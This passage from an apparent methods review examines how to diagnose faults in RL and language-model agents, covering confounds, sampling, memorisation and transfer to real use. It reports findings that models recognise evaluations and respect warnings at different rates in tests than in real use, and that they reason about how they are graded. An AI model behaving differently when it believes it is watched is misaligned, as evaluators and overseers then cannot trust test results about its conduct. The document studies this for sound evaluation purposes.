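A sign at the start of a corridor shows an agent which way to turn at the end. The agent succeeds in 90% of runs when the corridor is 10 steps long and 67% when it is 40 steps long. Fading memory could explain the drop, but an agent with perfect memory would have the same success rates if it had a 1% chance of falling into a pit at each step, since $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$ and $0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$. A longer corridor demands more memory, but it also gives the agent more chances to fall. Repeating the sign at the far end removes the need for memory without shortening the walk. If the agent still succeeds in only 67% of runs in the 40-step corridor, memory isn't the problem.

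Changes to an agent can have side effects too. When Mehta and colleagues removed the distance to the other aircraft from the collision-avoidance agent's information, its errors fell from 263 to 120. From the logs, it appears that agents without this information avoided collisions because they flew faster and farther, so the drop in errors may not mean that knowing the distance makes collisions more likely.

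Evaluators can better isolate a cause by adding one fault to a working environment. Zhang and colleagues put individual types of defect back into their repaired websites, trained the same kind of agent on each version and measured how much its success rate dropped. Content errors, such as malformed dates, had been the most common defects on the original sites, but many did little harm. Missing submit buttons and impossible completion conditions did the most harm, so an engineer who prioritized defects by how common they were would have fixed the wrong ones first.

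Rotating a maze or adding a summary to the hidden-map prompts isolates a property well. But adding numbers to the action in a generated environment, moving the coin in CoinRun, or building sibling tasks in *ProbeAgent* can change more than one property.

### The sample includes the states where the agent fails

Suppose an agent chooses badly in one out of every 500 states, and an evaluator tests it in 200 states drawn at random. The chance of missing the fault entirely is

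$$\left(\frac{499}{500}\right)^{200} \approx 0.67,$$

so in two out of three such tests, the evaluator would find nothing wrong. About 1,500 states would give a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. If the states come from the agent's own runs and the faulty ones are off-path, no number of runs is enough.

Tests spread evenly over each setting can still miss faults that depend on a combination of settings. AIProbe uses Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each setting into equal intervals and takes a value from every interval. With 100 tasks and 100 intervals, each interval of each setting appears exactly once. But if a fault occurs only when two settings each fall in one particular interval, the sample has a 1% chance of including that combination. In cooperative navigation, where three agents have to occupy three landmarks without colliding, even 10,000 tasks covered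 less than a ten-millionth of the possible combinations.

Evaluators can instead concentrate on places where failure seems likely. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) looks for these in the task definition. In Frozen Lake, for example, the agent has to cross ice without falling into a hole, so maps with more holes are natural ones to test. This approach needs no access to the agent, but it can miss faults in tasks that look easy, such as the altered Pong in which the opponent stands still.

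Mehta and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, a language model, to write tasks the agent would probably fail. In Lava, the ordinary agent failed 8,793 of these 10,000 tasks, compared with 6,815 of the evenly spread ones. But it had solved every solvable task in the evenly spread sample, so most of the extra failures were probably impossible tasks. A search for failures therefore also needs the feasibility check. Even when the failures are real, a sample that favours hard tasks can't show how often users would encounter them.

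Among the methods with a known optimum, the generated environments meet this assumption best, because the evaluator can draw states directly. Kong and colleagues also tested off-path positions in Chomp, but only a small sample. In the visible and hidden mazes, the researchers scored only the states that the models reached.

### The agent isn't recalling answers or reacting to being tested

Before Karim and Keon scrambled the letters in their protein data, Claude Opus 4.7 often named the best GB1 variant in the first round. An evaluator who knew nothing about its training would have recorded an exploration loss of zero in those runs and concluded that the model searched very well.

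Scrambling works because it changes the names in a task but not its structure. The same choices still lead to the same rewards, so $V^*$ is unchanged. An agent that works only from the rules and its observations should do equally well, but one that remembers the answer can no longer recognize it. The random task names on Park and colleagues' hidden grids serve the same purpose.

A score can drop after scrambling for reasons other than memorisation. Ordinary names can provide legitimate hints, as in Park and colleagues' pasta-cooking tasks, and scrambling removes them. A disguise can also make a task harder. When Rada and Lisý added 5 to every number in their version of tic-tac-toe, the models had to find three numbers that add up to 30 instead of 15. A fairer control would be an unfamiliar game that requires equally awkward sums. If a model did just as badly on that game, the arithmetic alone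 could explain the drop.

Agents that train from scratch in a small environment have no outside text to remember, but they can still memorise their training levels, so researchers test them on new ones.

Language models may also notice that they are in a test. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This doesn't matter for a diagnosis if the model behaves the same way regardless, which cheema (2026) calls evaluation invariance in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema complains that Anthropic reported how often the model showed awareness but gave little indication of how much this changed its behaviour.

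One way to measure the effect is to compare a test with similar situations in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes such a study of whether models respect warnings, and Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in comparable sessions with OpenAI's programming tool, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use. An evaluator who relied on the test would have overestimated how often these models ignore warnings in real use.

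The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain part of the gap. Models respected warnings 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting them, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they mistook the warning for a planted instruction. The cases that led to wrong guesses may have differed in other ways, so these figures alone don't prove that the guess changed the behaviour. The researchers also caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately.

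Guesses of this kind could also affect tests of ability. OpenAI found that, over part of their training, o3 and later models reasoned increasingly about how their tasks were graded or supervised, including in games and capability tests. In the maze with a key but no door, GPT-OSS-20B might have fetched the key because it assumed that a test wouldn't include one without a reason. A simple check would be to tell the model that some objects have no use.

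The studies that tested language models in mazes and on hidden maps mostly used newly generated tasks, so the models are unlikely to have recalled the answers from training. However, the studies didn't measure whether cues that they were being tested changed the models' behavior.

### The fault also matters in the intended use

If a company's software already gives GPT-4.1 the kind of summary that sharply reduced its exploration errors on the hidden grids, retraining the model to explore better would fix a fault that the company's customers rarely encounter.

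To test a diagnosis directly, researchers would take a fault found in a small environment, predict which real tasks it should impair, and check whether the agent fails those tasks more than others. Repairing the fault should then reduce those failures. There are few such tests, and none of the eight methods in the table below has been used to trace a fault into everyday use. Rajan and colleagues came closer when they found a bug in a toy task and then saw it in more complex environments.

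*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies why small language models repeat a tool call that has just failed, using two very different environments. One is a simulated office with twelve tools, where the researchers control exactly how each call goes wrong. In the other, the model writes whole functions and receives real error messages that quote the faulty line. Quoting the line could plausibly affect whether the model repeats it, and the office doesn't reproduce that detail. A fault that appears in both environments is less likely to be a product of either one.

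In the study of warnings, the test overstated the problem, so its rates were a poor guide to the rates in real use. But according to OpenAI, models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in production. The test could therefore help an engineer choose between models, though the evidence for this is limited to six models.

Evaluators can also build a test from a failure that has already happened in use, which ensures that the fault matters to someone. OpenAI did this after incidents with a model that worked on long tasks inside the company, and found that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour after deployment. But the company also rebuilt its safety system and added monitoring of whole runs, so the tests may not account for all of the improvement.

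Other studies show that training in simulated environments can improve results elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues trained small agents on websites they had generated, then tested the agents on three established benchmarks. The table shows the agents' success rates.

| Training | WebArena subset | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired sites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired sites, reward only for completing the task | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
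| Repaired sites, reward for progress as well | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

The gains were largest on WebShop and MiniWoB++, which resemble the generated sites more closely. On the WebArena tasks, the difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance.

The results for language models are also mostly positive. *Fara-1.5* (2026) reports that practice on imitations of four websites, including GitHub and Allrecipes, improved an agent's performance on the live sites, despite differences such as advertisements and changing layouts. In *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), training search agents in fictional worlds improved their scores on real questions by an average factor of 1.7 for older benchmarks and 2.2 for newer ones. Every agent did worse when it searched a larger, pooled collection of documents, although the paper describes the agents as robust to this change.

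In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), small models improved on agent benchmarks after training on synthetic tasks in simulated environments, but training on the existing ToolStar dataset brought no significant improvement. One of those benchmarks uses a language model to play the customer, so success on it doesn't show that the models would succeed with real customers.

These training studies are only indirect evidence for a diagnosis. If practice in a simulation improves results elsewhere, the two settings must share some demands. But an agent could learn general skills in a simulated shop and still make a particular mistake only in that shop.

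### How the eight methods compare

In the table, "partly" means the assumption holds for only some of the method's tests, or that the researchers checked it incompletely. "Untested" means that nobody has checked whether the diagnosed faults also occur in the intended use.

| Method | Task is possible | Reference matches | One change at a time | Enough states | No recall or test effects | Fault matters in use |
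|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bsuite | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Untested |
| Synthetic Monitoring Environments | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Untested |
| Connect Four and Chomp solvers | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Untested |
| Fully visible maze | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Untested |
| Hidden maps | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Untested |
| Repeated choices | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Untested |
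| CoinRun with moved coins | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Untested |
| *ProbeAgent* | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Untested |
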